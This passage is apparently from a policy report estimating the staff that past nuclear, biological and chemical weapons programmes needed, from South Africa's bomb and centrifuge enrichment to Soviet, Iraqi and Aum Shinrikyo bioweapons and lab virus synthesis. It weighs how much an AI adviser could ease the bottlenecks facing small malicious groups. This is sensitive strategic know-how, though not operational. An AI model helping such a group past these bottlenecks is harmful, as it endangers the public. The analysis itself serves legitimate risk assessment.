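The small wartime programmes that failed are weak evidence about how many scientists a bomb requires. Japan had about 100 researchers on the problem, and Germany's effort also stayed fairly small, but neither government paid for the production plants. Ord's account of Germany emphasises technical errors, while Wellerstein emphasises the German army's judgement in early 1942 that a bomb was feasible but too expensive, too risky and too slow to affect the war. On that reading, the failures don't show that a hundred good scientists were too few, because the scientists never had the chance to try.

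American scientific leaders were almost as doubtful until the British told them that a bomb needed much less enriched uranium than most people believed. The British estimate was too low, and the German one was closer to the truth. The United States built the bomb partly because a small group of experts had underestimated the work required.

### South Africa's weapons staff

South Africa built its weapons with a far smaller design and assembly staff than the United States. In 1971 its Atomic Energy Board received permission for secret research on nuclear explosives, officially for peaceful purposes. J. W. de Villiers, who by most accounts headed the programme in the 1970s, said that only three engineers worked on the early theoretical studies and related experiments. The Institute for Science and International Security, a Washington research group, includes his statement in its history of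 the programme.

The number matches Livermore's three physicists and is about as easy to misread, because de Villiers was describing only one part of the early research. The engineers worked for the Board, which had sent staff to Europe and the United States for nuclear training since the 1950s. In 1972 and 1973 a small team from the Board also used a state propulsion laboratory in the Cape, whose managers may not have known what the team was doing.

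The design was ready well before the uranium. A test without fissile material convinced the Board in May 1974 that a nuclear explosive was feasible, and the prime minister approved a limited programme that year. By mid-1977 the Board had built a device but had no uranium to put in it. The government had decided in 1969, before the weapons research began, to build the pilot enrichment plant. The plant still did not produce enough uranium for one device until the second half of 1979, and more designers would not have brought that date forward.

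These dates probably also explain why scholars disagree about how long South Africa took. MacKenzie and Spinardi's estimate of eight years fits a count from the research permission of 1971, and Hymans's estimate of five years fits a count from the prime minister's approval in 1974.

At the end of the 1970s the South African government put Armscor, the state arms company, in charge of making further weapons. In the early 1980s the programme employed about 100 people. About 40 worked directly on weapons, of whom only 20 built the devices, and the other 60 were administrators and security staff. By 1989 the programme employed 300 people, about half of them working directly on weapons. If the numbers grew steadily after the weapons facility opened in May 1981, the work took about 1,700 person-years, of which roughly 800 went directly into weapons.

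The team of 20 that built the devices was about the same size as the 19-person terrorist team that Lewis and Zimmerman imagined. But the South Africans had advantages that a terrorist group would lack. They began with designs and test results from a decade of government research, and another state body delivered their uranium. They also had job security and legal protection, and didn't have to hide from the police.

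The weapons programme's budget was small by the standards of national defence. At 1994 exchange rates, the programme cost about $2.9 million a year in the early 1980s and $5.9 million to $7.4 million a year by the end. A new complex and improvements to the old building added about $10 million.

Much of this effort went into making the weapons better. Armscor's engineers regarded the Board's 1979 device as substandard because it did not meet their requirements for safety, security and reliability, and no aircraft could deliver it. They finished their own first device in April 1982, but did not finish one that met all their requirements until August 1987. Secrecy also slowed them, because they had to make many parts themselves. South Africa illustrates Bunn and Wier's point that armed forces require more of a weapon than terrorists would. By a terrorist's lower standard, the country had its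 weapon in 1979, before Armscor's staff had built anything, although nobody tested that device in an explosion.

None of these headcounts includes the enrichment plant's staff, who belonged to a separate organisation. The plant's scientists and technicians spent years on trial and error before producing significant amounts of enriched uranium. When sanctions kept them from buying what they wanted, they eventually found their own solutions. The country therefore needed many more skilled people than the weapons staff, and these additional people worked on the part of the project that took longest.

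Foreigners helped less with South Africa's weapons than with its general nuclear expertise. The United States supplied a research reactor and, until the mid-1970s, its fuel. South Africa later bought machine tools and other equipment abroad in breach of sanctions. It had a long secret relationship with Israel, but the Institute for Science and International Security concludes from the available evidence that Israel probably did not help significantly with weapon design.

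### Kemp's study of the centrifuge

South Africa used an enrichment process of its own, but most later programmes chose the gas centrifuge, which enriches uranium by spinning it at high speed. R. Scott Kemp, a nuclear scientist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), argues that this machine has ended the need for a huge workforce. In *The Nonproliferation Emperor Has No Clothes*, Kemp (2014) reviewed the history of centrifuge development in twenty countries and studies that the American and British governments had once kept secret. He concludes that nearly all states could now build a basic centrifuge without foreign help.

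Kemp, quoted in *Progress in uranium enrichment for weapons* (Milan, 2025), writes that by the 1960s "a handful of engineers and a few dozen technicians" could build a centrifuge plant that would enrich enough uranium for one bomb a year. Kemp compares this with the wartime diffusion plant at Oak Ridge, which used an older method of enrichment and employed some 12,000 people at its peak. In 2014 a centrifuge plant of that capacity might have cost as little as $20 million.

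The two workforces are not strictly comparable. The Oak Ridge plant was enormous and built in a rush, and it actually employed 12,000 people, whereas the few dozen technicians are Kemp's estimate of how many would be enough for a centrifuge plant. But even if a centrifuge plant took ten times as many people as Kemp estimates, it would need only a small fraction of the wartime number.

Expert advice from AI would do little to reduce the number of operators in a plant that needs thousands of them. If a few dozen skilled people can do the whole job, their knowledge is a much larger part of what the project needs, and a good adviser could make more difference. The material would still be a bottleneck, but it would depend more on expertise and less on the size of a country's workforce.

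Kemp's best evidence that a small group is enough comes from an American experiment of the early 1960s. The Atomic Energy Commission, the government body then in charge of nuclear weapons, paid the Union Carbide Nuclear Company to develop centrifuges and find out how much they would help other countries to get the bomb. According to Kemp's account, quoted in the National Security Archive's *Early Atomic Energy Commission Studies Show Concern over Gas Centrifuge Proliferation risk* (2012), a team of at most 15 people took 15 months to solve the centrifuge's technical problems, learn to make every part themselves and get a group of centrifuges running together.

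That comes to less than 19 person-years. Like the Livermore physicists' three person-years, this covers only part of a weapons project. The team was not trying to build even a pilot plant, and it did not have to supply a bomb.

The 15 people at Union Carbide also started from an existing Soviet design. American researchers had tried to build a practical centrifuge during the war and given up. After the war, captured German and Austrian scientists in the Soviet Union worked on the problem for years, with little sign of success at first. One of them, Gernot Zippe, went home in the 1950s, described the Soviet machine to American officials, and spent about two years reproducing it at the University of Virginia. A full account of the effort behind the Union Carbide machine would therefore include much of the Soviet programme.

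Ord's explanation for the wartime failure lends some support to the view that a few people with the right knowledge can do a great deal. The changes that made the centrifuge practical were fairly minor and used existing engineering techniques. The American and Soviet wartime teams committed to a basic design too early and kept adjusting it instead of reconsidering its main parts. Ord thinks they could have succeeded during the war. If so, the United States employed thousands of people at Oak Ridge partly because nobody had found a better idea in time. An adviser that pointed out the better idea would have saved far more labour than one that did any single worker's job.

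### How many countries did it alone

Kemp's conclusion depends partly on how many countries developed centrifuges without major foreign help, and published summaries of the study differ. LobeLog's *Rethinking the Prevention of Nuclear Proliferation* gives 13 of 20 states, while Nextgov's *Expert* (2014) gives 14 countries and counts 21 programmes. In MIT News' *3 Questions*, Kemp's interviewer says the article lists "more than a dozen" countries that developed the technology independently. "More than a dozen" is therefore the safest figure. Deciding what counts as major help is a much bigger difficulty, because nearly every programme learned something from abroad.

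This study counts a programme as successful if it produced a working centrifuge, even if it never produced a weapon. Sweden, Italy and other countries developed centrifuges but never built a bomb. Kemp thinks most of these countries stopped because they valued their economic and security ties more than an arsenal. Their experience shows that many states can develop centrifuges, but it is little help in estimating how many people they would have needed for the remaining work on a weapon.

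Critics of the small-team argument can also point to the support available to these teams. A group of 15 at Union Carbide could call on one of the largest industrial companies in the United States, which had run the diffusion plant at Oak Ridge since the war. The group's engineers presumably had colleagues with well over a decade of experience with uranium. They could order materials, use good workshops and ask for help, and a headcount of 15 doesn't include any of this support. Sweden and Italy were industrial countries with good universities and could give their own teams similar support.

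Union Carbide expected less industrialised countries to have more trouble producing weapons material with centrifuges. In 1960 its analysts estimated how long three types of country would take, and they revised the estimates in 1964, according to the National Security Archive.

| Type of country | 1960 estimate | 1964 estimate, without knowledge of American work | 1964 estimate, with some knowledge of American work |
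|---|---|---|---|
| Highly industrial, such as Germany or Sweden | 5 years | 8 years | 5 years |
| Intermediate, such as Israel or Brazil | 6.5 years | about 9 years | about 7 years |
| Non-industrial, such as Cuba or Egypt | 8 years, with help from an industrial country | Not possible | about 9 years, with foreign advisers and imported equipment |

The 1964 figures give an unusually direct estimate of the value of technical information. It would save a highly industrial country three of the eight years it would otherwise need, and an intermediate one about two of nine. A non-industrial country would need foreign advisers and equipment as well as the information. An AI system might supply the information and some of the advice, but not the equipment. The figures were a contractor's informed guesses, and the estimate for a highly industrial country working alone rose by three years between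 1960 and 1964. This is some reason to distrust early estimates, including optimistic ones about small teams.

Later events fit the table fairly well. Pakistan based its enrichment programme on technology that A. Q. Khan had stolen from a European consortium in the mid-1970s, and Iran began its own with help from Pakistan. But neither case proves that the help was essential, because a country that accepts help may only be saving time.

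Kemp answers the point about industrial states by arguing that the world has changed since 1964. Kemp told MIT News that centrifuges needed the best engineering and manufacturing tools of the 1950s, and that ordinary modern tools have long since surpassed those. On this account, the technological barrier was once real but slowly disappeared in the 1970s and 1980s. The research behind the claim included interviews with technical directors from nearly a dozen countries, including Pakistan and Iran. The reply is strong on tools but less convincing on people, because a country can import a good machine tool much faster than it can train a good machinist.

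The twenty countries may also make the rest look more capable than they are. A government that doubts its own engineers is less likely to start a centrifuge programme, so the countries that tried were probably more capable than average. Extending their record to "nearly all states" therefore requires an assumption about the countries that never tried. In 1960 an official at the Atomic Energy Commission gave a more cautious estimate, that 20 to 30 countries besides the leaders had the necessary skills. The number is surely higher now, but whether it includes nearly every state is a matter of judgement.

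### Large staffs that failed

Headcount alone predicts very little about whether a nuclear programme will produce a weapon. Iraq's well-staffed and well-funded programme produced none, while South Africa's produced six with a weapons staff of a few hundred. The comparison is not entirely fair, because Iraq also suffered an air raid and then a war, and South Africa's figure excludes everyone at the enrichment plant.

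Kemp agrees that people and institutions can still stop a programme. In Kemp's view, the remaining difficulty for a state is knowing how to run research and development. Libya, and possibly Iraq, seem to have failed because of their own politics, bureaucracy and culture. Kemp, who studied machines, and Hymans, who studied management, therefore reach much the same conclusion, at least about the programmes that failed. But Kemp expects such weaknesses to stop only a small subset of future programmes, while Hymans found that most projects begun since 1970 had failed.

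If Kemp is right, most states that want a nuclear weapon already have the institutions to use technical advice, and an AI adviser would mainly save them time. If failures like Iraq's are typical, many programmes would waste the advice as they waste other resources. Kemp adds that technical obstacles make institutional weaknesses worse, so an adviser that removed some of those obstacles might help even a badly run programme a little.

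## How many people biological and chemical weapons programmes have employed

Biological and chemical weapons programmes have varied enormously in size. The Soviet Union employed tens of thousands of people on biological weapons, while the Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo relied on about a dozen leaders and an unknown number of helpers. Neither kind of weapon needs fissile material, the main bottleneck in nuclear programmes. The staff figures are less reliable than those for nuclear programmes because most of the governments hid their biological and chemical programmes or denied they existed.

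A dash in the table marks a missing figure.

| Programme | Years | Staff at the peak | Scientists among them | Cost | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Soviet Union, biological | 1928–1992 | 35,000–70,000 | About 9,000 scientists and engineers in the largest organisation | About $35 billion | 13 agents tested for use as weapons by 1990 |
| United States, biological | 1943–69 | — | — | About $700 million | Small arsenal based on about six agents, later destroyed |
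| Iraq, biological | 1974–78 and 1985–91 | 100–500 | — | Over $80 million in the last five years | 182 filled warheads and bombs, probably not very effective |
| South Africa, biological | 1981–93 | 70 at the main laboratory | 40, including technicians | Over $30 million | Poisons for assassination, no large-scale production |
| South Africa, chemical | 1981–93 | About 120 at the main company | — | — | Mostly riot-control agents |
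| Aum Shinrikyo, biological | 1990–95 | About a dozen leaders, helpers — | — | About $10 million | No known casualties |
| Aum Shinrikyo, chemical | Up to 1995 | The same leaders, helpers — | — | — | 20 deaths in two attacks |

The costs come from Ben Ouagrham-Gormley's book on biological weapons. They are in dollars from different decades, so only large differences between them are meaningful.

### The Soviet Union and the United States

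The Soviet leadership approved a large expansion of its biological weapons programme at the end of 1971, a few months before it signed the treaty that bans such weapons (Leitenberg, *The Biological Weapons Program of the Soviet Union*, 2014). At its height the programme employed about 65,000 scientists, engineers and technicians at 40 to 50 facilities (Smithson, *Factors in illicit bioweapons programs*). Roughly 30,000 of them worked for Biopreparat, an organisation that posed as a civilian drug and vaccine business. The Ministry of Defence employed about 15,000 and the Ministry of Agriculture about 10,000, and the remaining 10,000 worked elsewhere. At that size, the programme would have matched the Manhattan Project's total person-years about every three and a half years.

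Other estimates differ by up to a factor of two. *Bioweapons from Russia*, published in Issues in Science and Technology, gives a total of about 70,000 people, including 40,000 at Biopreparat. The Federation of American Scientists (FAS) gives 25,000 to 32,000, plus about 10,000 in military laboratories. It also cites an estimate of more than 40,000 workers for the whole country, 9,000 of them scientists. *Bioweapons from Russia* gives almost exactly the same numbers for Biopreparat alone, so someone has probably mistaken the Biopreparat figures for national totals.

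The two highest totals are not independent, because both draw heavily on the account of Ken Alibek, a former deputy director of Biopreparat who moved to the United States. American intelligence analysts thought Alibek exaggerated how much the Soviet plants could produce, although Smithson notes that Western visitors later found astonishing capacity at some of them. *The Soviet Biological Weapons Program and Its Legacy in Today's Russia* (Zilinskas, 2016) reports that all the official documents were still classified, so better figures may be a long way off. It adds that nearly everything outsiders know comes from people on the civilian side, which probably makes the figure for military staff the least reliable. A total in the "tens of thousands" is safe, but anything more exact rests largely on the word of a few former insiders.

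Many of these people were not weapons scientists. About 9,000 of Biopreparat's 40,000 employees were scientists and engineers, and only a minority of people across the programme had doctorates. Many Biopreparat plants also made ordinary medicines and veterinary products. An estimate repeated by FAS puts the number of scientists who were experts on deadly pathogens at only 1,000 to 2,000, or about 1.5% to 3% of a staff of 65,000. Scientists made up a similar share of the Manhattan Project's hires. The number of pathogen experts is the closest available figure for the size of a core team. But not all of these experts were necessarily essential, so the core team may have been smaller, or it may have included engineers whom the estimate leaves out.

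Staff losses during the collapse of the Soviet economy give a rough idea of whom managers valued most. Between 1990 and 1996, a leading institute at Obolensk, near Moscow, lost 54% of its staff but only 28% of its scientists with doctorates. Issues in Science and Technology reports that some directors tried to keep their best people by dismissing junior scientists and technicians, apparently because they thought junior staff were easier to replace. Senior scientists may also have had more reason to stay.

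By 1990 the Soviet Union had tested 13 agents together with the means to deliver them, but Leitenberg writes that the stockpile contained only older types of agent and none from the genetic research that had justified the expansion. He adds that almost every line of Soviet research after 1972 followed one already visible in the earlier American programme.

The American programme is easier to compare by cost than by headcount. It ran from 1943 until President Nixon ended it in November 1969, and produced a small arsenal based on about half a dozen agents. By Ben Ouagrham-Gormley's figures, the Soviet Union spent fifty times as much and weaponised about twice as many agents. She regards the American results as limited, but Bill Patrick, one of the programme's leading scientists, recalled that the last big field trials, in 1968, went better than the staff had expected. EU Non-Proliferation eLearning's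 *Biological Warfare and Bioterrorism* quotes him as saying that the results left no doubt about the weapons' strategic value.

The number of agents is a crude measure of success, and it makes the Soviet programme look more wasteful than it was. The Soviet Union kept at least seven or eight plants on standby, ready to begin mass production before a major war. Their staff greatly increased the programme's headcount while adding almost nothing to its number of agents. A group planning a single attack would not need such plants, so the Soviet total is a very poor guide to the minimum number of people required.

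Some of the waste was real, however. For decades Soviet leaders backed the agronomist Trofim Lysenko, who rejected genetics, and anyone who taught the subject properly risked their career. Partly as a result, the weapons programme achieved so little in the 1960s that the military considered closing it, according to an insider whom Zilinskas cites. Secrecy also wasted effort. Smithson describes four levels of clearance, and scientists at the lowest did not know they were working on weapons. Newcomers learned that they must not talk to colleagues in neighbouring laboratories. Similar secrecy had done little harm among the plant operators at Oak Ridge, but researchers need to discuss their results.

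The Soviet state could also compel people to work for it. In the late 1930s and 1940s, the secret police arrested microbiologists and put some to work in prison laboratories. In later decades, many scientists objected to the work but did not dare to leave. A private group has far less power over trained people and would lose many of those it recruited.

### Iraq and South Africa

Figures for Iraq's biological weapons staff range from about ten to about 500. Iraq's first attempt started in the mid-1970s, and the government shut down the institute responsible in 1978, citing poor results, according to the United Nations inspectors' report, UNMOVIC's *Biological Weapons Programme of Iraq* (2005). Serious military work resumed only in 1985, when Iraq set up a staff of ten at its main chemical weapons complex, according to a briefing for the UK Parliament.

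According to *Iraq's Biological Weapons Program*, Iraqi officials told inspectors after the Gulf War of 1991 that the country had run only a small defensive programme involving ten or so people. This was about right for 1985 but far too low for 1990. Drawing on a United Nations report and interviews with inspectors, Smithson estimates that around 500 scientists, engineers and technicians eventually took part. Ben Ouagrham-Gormley gives about 100. The estimates may differ because Smithson includes people who worked on production and delivery, but neither comes from a staff list.

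If Iraq's staff grew steadily from ten in 1985 to its final size at the end of 1990, the work took about 300 person-years by the lower estimate and 1,400 by the higher. On a similar assumption, South Africa's nuclear weapons staff put in about 1,700. By the start of 1991, the Iraqis had filled 25 missile warheads and 157 bombs, all of which they later said they had destroyed unused. Both the United Nations inspectors and Ben Ouagrham-Gormley thought the bombs would have worked poorly.

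Still, Iraq's programme started with ten people and had filled weapons less than six years later. The staff had advantages that the headcount doesn't reflect. They could use the chemical programme's laboratories and munitions, and the government took over civilian plants for them, with equipment that other people had already installed and run. Rihab Taha, who led the research group, had recently finished a doctorate in microbiology in Britain.

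Iraq's experience suggests that good management doesn't always decide the outcome. In the 1970s the programme attracted top graduates with offers of foreign study, and it failed. Smithson reports that by the mid-1980s loyalty to the ruling party counted for more than grades or technical skill, yet this was when the programme made most of its progress. In 1984 the government had imprisoned four of its senior managers for not achieving enough, according to the Washington Institute's *Iraq's Biological Warfare Program*. The later programme had far stronger political support, which seems a likelier reason for its progress than the threat of prison. A programme with money and a powerful patron can apparently make some progress despite poor management, though poor management may be partly why the resulting weapons were of low quality.

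Iraq's chemical weapons programme was much bigger. Foreign companies largely designed and built its main complex, which is far more complete help than advice. Iraq began using chemical weapons against Iran in 1983, and in 1988 it killed civilians with them in the Kurdish town of Halabja. A reliable staff total would be valuable because this is one of the few modern programmes whose weapons a government used on a large scale in war.

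South Africa's programme, Project Coast, was smaller and has firmer numbers, although its dates are uncertain. President de Klerk ordered it to end in 1993, but Rappert, Tandwa and Gould's *Verification and Transparency* gives 1995 as the closing year. According to NTI's *South Africa Biological Overview*, the main biological laboratory employed 70 people at its peak, including 40 scientists and technicians. The laboratory cost about 40 million rand to build and equip and 10 million a year to run. The army set it up as a private company that also did contract work for industry, which made it easier to recruit good scientists. According to NTI's *South Africa Chemical Overview*, a second company of the same kind, with about 120 staff, did the chemical work.

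These two companies had only about 190 people between them at their peaks, but they also drew on universities and commercial firms. Assassination and crowd control were among the programme's main aims. The biological laboratory produced poisons for killing individual opponents of the government and never made biological agents on a large scale. Nobody seems to have asked its 70 people to do more, so its limited output doesn't show that they were too few. The chemical company manufactured riot-control agents in large quantities.

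### Aum Shinrikyo

Aum Shinrikyo, a Japanese cult, ran the largest known biological weapons programme outside a state. It grew out of a yoga studio that Shoko Asahara founded in Tokyo in the mid-1980s, and by 1995 it had about 10,000 members in Japan. Asahara prophesied the end of the world. He decided to bring it about after the cult spent millions of dollars on the 1990 parliamentary election and won hardly any votes.

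Most of what outsiders know about the biological work comes from *Aum Shinrikyo* (2011), a study led by Richard Danzig, a former US Secretary of the Navy. Yuki, Hough and colleagues interviewed and corresponded with former leaders of the cult for the study, including some on death row. It seems nobody had questioned the leaders closely about the biological programme before, because the Japanese authorities were more interested in the chemical attacks.

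The number of Aum Shinrikyo members who worked on weapons is uncertain. According to Bleek's *Revisiting Aum Shinrikyo*, about a dozen people in Asahara's inner circle personally carried out the attacks and several murders. Ordinary members helped staff the production sites, often without knowing what they were making. Few of the cult's 300 or more scientists seem to have had a leading role in the biological work.

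Seiichi Endo, who ran that work, had studied agricultural and veterinary medicine and then begun doctoral research on viruses. Another senior member was a medical doctor. Their formal qualifications look better than those of the novices in Karnofsky's threshold. Ben Ouagrham-Gormley estimates that Aum spent about $10 million on biological weapons over six years, far more than Karnofsky's $50,000.

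The cult tried to spread biological agents around Tokyo several times between 1990 and 1995. As far as anyone knows, these attacks harmed nobody, and the police did not notice the first ones. But the cult's nerve gas attacks in the city of Matsumoto in 1994 and on the Tokyo subway in March 1995 killed 20 people, according to Global Security Newswire's *Cult Demonstrates Chemical Terrorism Threat* (2011). The Tokyo attack alone killed 13 people and injured more than 5,500, according to Zanders (2016) in *Assessing the Risk of Chemical and Biological Weapons Proliferation to Terrorists*.

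### Why the biological attacks failed

Danzig attributed much of the failure to a lack of skill. Endo was an expert on viruses, but the cult's projects needed someone with practical experience in a different branch of microbiology. Danzig said at the study's launch that such work requires a "hands-on feel" that Endo had never acquired. Milton Leitenberg had reached a similar conclusion before these interviews were published, writing in *Assessing the Biological Weapons and Bioterrorism Threat* (2005) that the cult never obtained suitable material and apparently could not work successfully with what it had. Philipp Bleek, who worked on the early stages of Danzig's study, also stresses practical experience, but thinks the cult's bungling mattered about as much as the difficulty of the task.

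The cult often bungled its work. Asahara changed its priorities on a whim, and his followers lost interest in projects quickly and paid little attention to technical problems. Some of them travelled to Serbia to look for plans for an earthquake machine in Nikola Tesla's papers. The leaders did much of the work themselves, including driving the trucks. This meant fewer people knew the secret, but the dozen people involved were also helping to run a religion of 10,000 members and had little time to master new skills. The leaders also exaggerated their progress to please Asahara, so the only person who could have changed course was badly informed.

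Secrecy made all this worse. The cult's leaders feared that someone might trace an attack to them, so they avoided ordinary suppliers and could not easily ask outside specialists what they were doing wrong. The cult's experience fits Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley's claim in *Barriers to Bioweapons* that hiding a programme restricts the flow of knowledge within it.

The police disrupted the programme without knowing that it existed. In the autumn of 1990 they arrested three of the cult's leaders for fraud in a land purchase. The others expected a raid and dismantled their chemical and biological facilities, and the biological work did not resume until 1992. Danzig called the police "remarkably lax" but thought their occasional actions set the cult back several times. In 1993 neighbours complained about a foul smell from one of the cult's buildings, and officers took samples, but nobody tested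 them until after the subway attack.

The order of events shows that some of these explanations are not sufficient on their own. The first biological attacks failed in early 1990, months before the arrests, so police pressure cannot explain those failures. Haste explains the first failures better than the later ones, because the cult returned to the problem in 1992, had time to learn from its mistakes, and failed again.

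The chemical programme is an even more useful comparison because it had the same leader and secrecy and faced the same police, yet its members killed 20 people. Bad management therefore cannot fully explain the biological failure. Something about the biological work or the people assigned to it must also have mattered, which supports Danzig and Leitenberg. The comparison is limited because the two kinds of work differ in many ways besides the skill of the staff. The chemical programme was not especially competent either, since several attempts to murder individuals with chemical agents failed.

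The cult therefore seems to have failed mainly because it lacked skill, and bad management kept it from making up for that. A better-run group with $10 million and hundreds of scientists would probably have noticed that it had the wrong specialist in charge and looked for another. This reading depends heavily on convicted men's memories of events more than a decade earlier, and some of them had reasons to play down their own part. Bleek and Danzig also drew on the same interviews, so their agreement is weaker evidence than if they had worked separately.

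Aum is also only one case, and a very strange one. The closest comparison is al-Qaeda, which spent several years trying to develop biological weapons before the end of 2001. Leitenberg found that it had apparently not begun laboratory work when American forces arrived in Afghanistan.

### Whether advice would have been enough

The help most likely to have changed the outcome would have been an experienced colleague who worked beside Endo, noticed mistakes and had the standing to tell Asahara about them. Such a person would have supplied practical skill and honest reports as well as knowledge. An adviser who only answered questions could have supplied the knowledge, but would have had to rely on the cult's own account of its laboratory work. People who exaggerated their progress to Asahara might have misled an adviser too, or seen no reason to ask for help.

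Bleek calls the failure overdetermined, because the cult faced several obstacles, any one of which would probably have been enough to stop it. This is reassuring about advice that helps with only one obstacle, but less so about advice that helps with all of them. Suppose, to use invented numbers, that a group faces five independent obstacles and has a 20% chance of getting past each. It will get past all five about once in 3,000 attempts. A specialist who removes one obstacle completely raises that to about one in 600. An adviser who removes none of them, but increases the chance of getting past each to 50%, raises it to one in 32.

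A human specialist is usually more like the first kind of helper, and a capable AI system might be more like the second. Aum's long list of problems is therefore better protection against a single recruit than against an adviser with moderate knowledge of every field. But the calculation is too pessimistic if the obstacles had a common cause. If bad management caused all five, an adviser who didn't change it might not have improved any of the chances much.

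An AI adviser might have got round one part of the management problem. Admitting ignorance to Asahara was dangerous, but members could have asked an AI questions in private. This might have helped the people doing the work to find their own mistakes, though it would not have corrected Asahara's beliefs or given them practical skill.

More time might have helped the cult in some of the same ways as advice. Bleek points out that its members kept trying after each failure and tried to correct their errors, and he warns that a failed attack may be a sign that a more successful one is coming. An equally persistent group with better luck with the police would have had more years to learn.

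Good advice could also have ended the biological programme early. If an honest expert had told Asahara in 1990 that his followers were getting nowhere, the cult might have moved its money and people to other weapons sooner, which would not necessarily have saved lives. Asahara eventually blamed the failures on the Americans rather than on his own staff. He concluded that they had exaggerated the danger of biological terrorism to trick groups like his into wasting their time on it.

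## What individuals and small teams have done with pathogens

Legitimate research provides the best evidence that work on dangerous pathogens takes fewer people than it used to. Since 2002, several small teams have made viruses in the laboratory without starting from a sample. Malicious groups have achieved much less, even when they had more scientists and far more money, as Aum Shinrikyo did.

### The poliovirus and horsepox experiments

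In 2002 Jeronimo Cello, Aniko Paul and Eckard Wimmer, scientists at Stony Brook in New York, announced that they had synthesized poliovirus, the first virus made this way. The US Department of Defense paid for the work, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Synthetic Poliovirus*. Disarmament Diplomacy put the cost at $300,000 and said the team had needed a well-equipped laboratory.

The work took two years according to The Independent, and three according to *Virus built from scratch* (2003), which cites the journal Nature. If the three scientists had worked on it full time, they would have put in six to nine person-years, two to three times as much as the Livermore physicists spent on their paper design. They probably had other work too, so the true figure is likely to be lower.

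The year after the poliovirus announcement, a team led by the genome scientist Craig Venter took two weeks to make a different virus, which infects only bacteria. The drop from three years to two weeks overstates the progress, because the viruses were different, Venter's team was among the most experienced in the world, and the two weeks probably leave out its preparation time.

In 2016, David Evans, a virologist at the University of Alberta in Canada, told a World Health Organization committee that he and a colleague had made horsepox virus, an extinct relative of smallpox that does not threaten people. The experiment alarmed biosecurity specialists more than any other. Evans said it had cost $100,000 and taken six months, or one person-year if both worked full time. He later worked with a drug company that hoped to turn the virus into a smallpox vaccine.

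A laboratory that is already prepared can work even faster. WHO's smallpox advisers noted in 2021 that scientists in one country had rebuilt the virus that causes COVID-19 before that country reported its first case.

The teams and viruses were different, so the figures can't show exactly how much less effort the work now takes. None of the teams was making a weapon, so their person-years cover only part of what a weapons programme has to do. Still, in 2016 two people could do work that no number of people could have done a century ago.

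### People missing from the author list

The horsepox figures cover only the last stage of a much longer effort. In *Policy Case Study*, a review sponsored by the US Air Force Academy, Berger, DiEuliis and colleagues (2018) examined Evans's earlier publications and found that the laboratory had developed and refined its procedures well before 2016. The six-month figure also leaves out the skills and materials the laboratory already had. Scientific American's *Scientists Re-created an Extinct Virus* gives the cost as about $100,000 "plus labor", so the figure apparently excludes salaries, which are often the largest expense in research.

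According to *The evolution of the United States nucleic acid screening policies*, the Nobel laureate David Baltimore and a doctoral student, Vincent Racaniello, laid the scientific groundwork for the 2002 poliovirus result more than 20 years earlier. Few virologists were surprised by the result.

The Stony Brook team also relied on skills that it had not written down. Tucker (2011) reports that Kathleen Vogel interviewed the scientists and found that they drew heavily on intuition acquired over years of practice. The visiting Belgian researcher could not make this New York laboratory's technique work at home, and *Synthetic Biology and Biosecurity* reports that the published method gave readers no warning of that difficulty. Tucker adds that knowledge shared across a group is especially hard to move to another laboratory.

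An author list also omits most of the supporting workforce. Both teams bought some of their materials from commercial suppliers, whose chemists and engineers did part of the work. Universities provide technicians, safety officers, shared equipment and a building that meets the rules for handling viruses. The 15 engineers who developed centrifuges at Union Carbide had similar support from their company.

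It is harder to say how much of this a malicious group would have to provide for itself. The group would not need to repeat the research of the 1980s, because the results are in libraries. But it could not count on the same help from others, since some suppliers check who their customers are, and an experienced colleague might ask what the work was for. A secret group would therefore realistically need more than two or three people, but far fewer than contributed to the science over the decades.

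### WHO's advisers on the skill required

In 2015, before hearing about horsepox, a scientific working group advising WHO examined whether someone could recreate the smallpox virus, which has not infected anyone since the late 1970s. It concluded that a skilled laboratory technician, or undergraduates who worked with viruses, could do it in a relatively simple laboratory. But WHO's *The Independent Advisory Group on Public Health Implications of Synthetic Biology Technology* (2015) also quotes the group as calling the task "quite complex", and says it would require deliberate and sustained effort. A summary in WHO's *Smallpox eradication* (2016) is more cautious about the present, saying that the work will become easier and cheaper and may be possible in small laboratories.

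These were all forecasts until Evans's announcement gave the advisers an actual result with a related virus. They wrote that the work did not take much money or time and "did not require exceptional biochemical knowledge or skills", as quoted in Undark's *It’s easier than ever to make DNA from scratch*. But Evans, who sat on the same committee, told Undark that the work "takes a tremendous amount of technical skill". Berger and colleagues agreed with Evans. They judged that the work needed a high level of tacit knowledge, and that those able to repeat it would be well-resourced groups already doing research on the same family of viruses.

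The two judgements can be reconciled, because a skill can be unexceptional among virologists and still take years to acquire. A committee of smallpox specialists would naturally compare Evans's team with other specialists. Experts may also forget how much they know, as the veterans Ben Ouagrham-Gormley interviewed seem to have done. The undergraduates in the 2015 report probably also had a supervisor, who should be counted in the core team.

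Evans had a reason to stress the difficulty, since critics accused the team of showing terrorists what to do. But the independent reviewers agreed with him, and they based their reasons on the laboratory's publications, not his word. Most likely, a novice could not have repeated the experiment in 2016, but a fairly large number of trained people could have learned to.

According to WHO's *Smallpox eradication* (2019), members of WHO's committee recalled the 2015 conclusion that the risk of smallpox returning had increased, and said the horsepox work had brought this to the forefront.

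### Estimates of how many people have the skills

Kevin Esvelt, a biotechnologist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, has published the best-known estimates of how many people could make a virus in this way. In *Pandemic virus prediction and the proliferation of accessible weapons of mass destruction*, his 2021 testimony to a committee of the US Congress, he began with the two million or more people who had received a doctorate in the life sciences or a related field over the previous 30 years. He assumed that one in 20 had some relevant laboratory training, and that one in 20 of those was skilled and practised enough to succeed, which leaves 5,000 people. He thought the number of capable technicians and students might be similar.

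Eleven months later, Esvelt (2022) gave an estimate six times as high in *Delay, Detect, Defend*. He counted about 2,500 American doctorates in virology over 20 years and assumed that at least three times as many scientists in neighbouring fields had the same abilities, which makes 10,000 in the United States. The country trains about a third of such scientists, so the world total would be about 30,000. The Carnegie Endowment's paper seems to base its calculation about willing experts on this figure.

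Esvelt's estimate of the number of skilled people rose from 5,000 to 30,000 in a year because he used a different method, and he had presented the first figure as a cautious minimum. Both estimates depend on fractions that nobody has measured. If the two fractions in the first estimate were each one in 10 instead of one in 20, the result would be 20,000, and if they were each one in 50, it would be 800. The second estimate does not exclude virologists who never learned the relevant skills, or who learned them 20 years ago and now run a department. If only one in five of the 30,000 could do the work, the total would be 6,000, close to the earlier figure.

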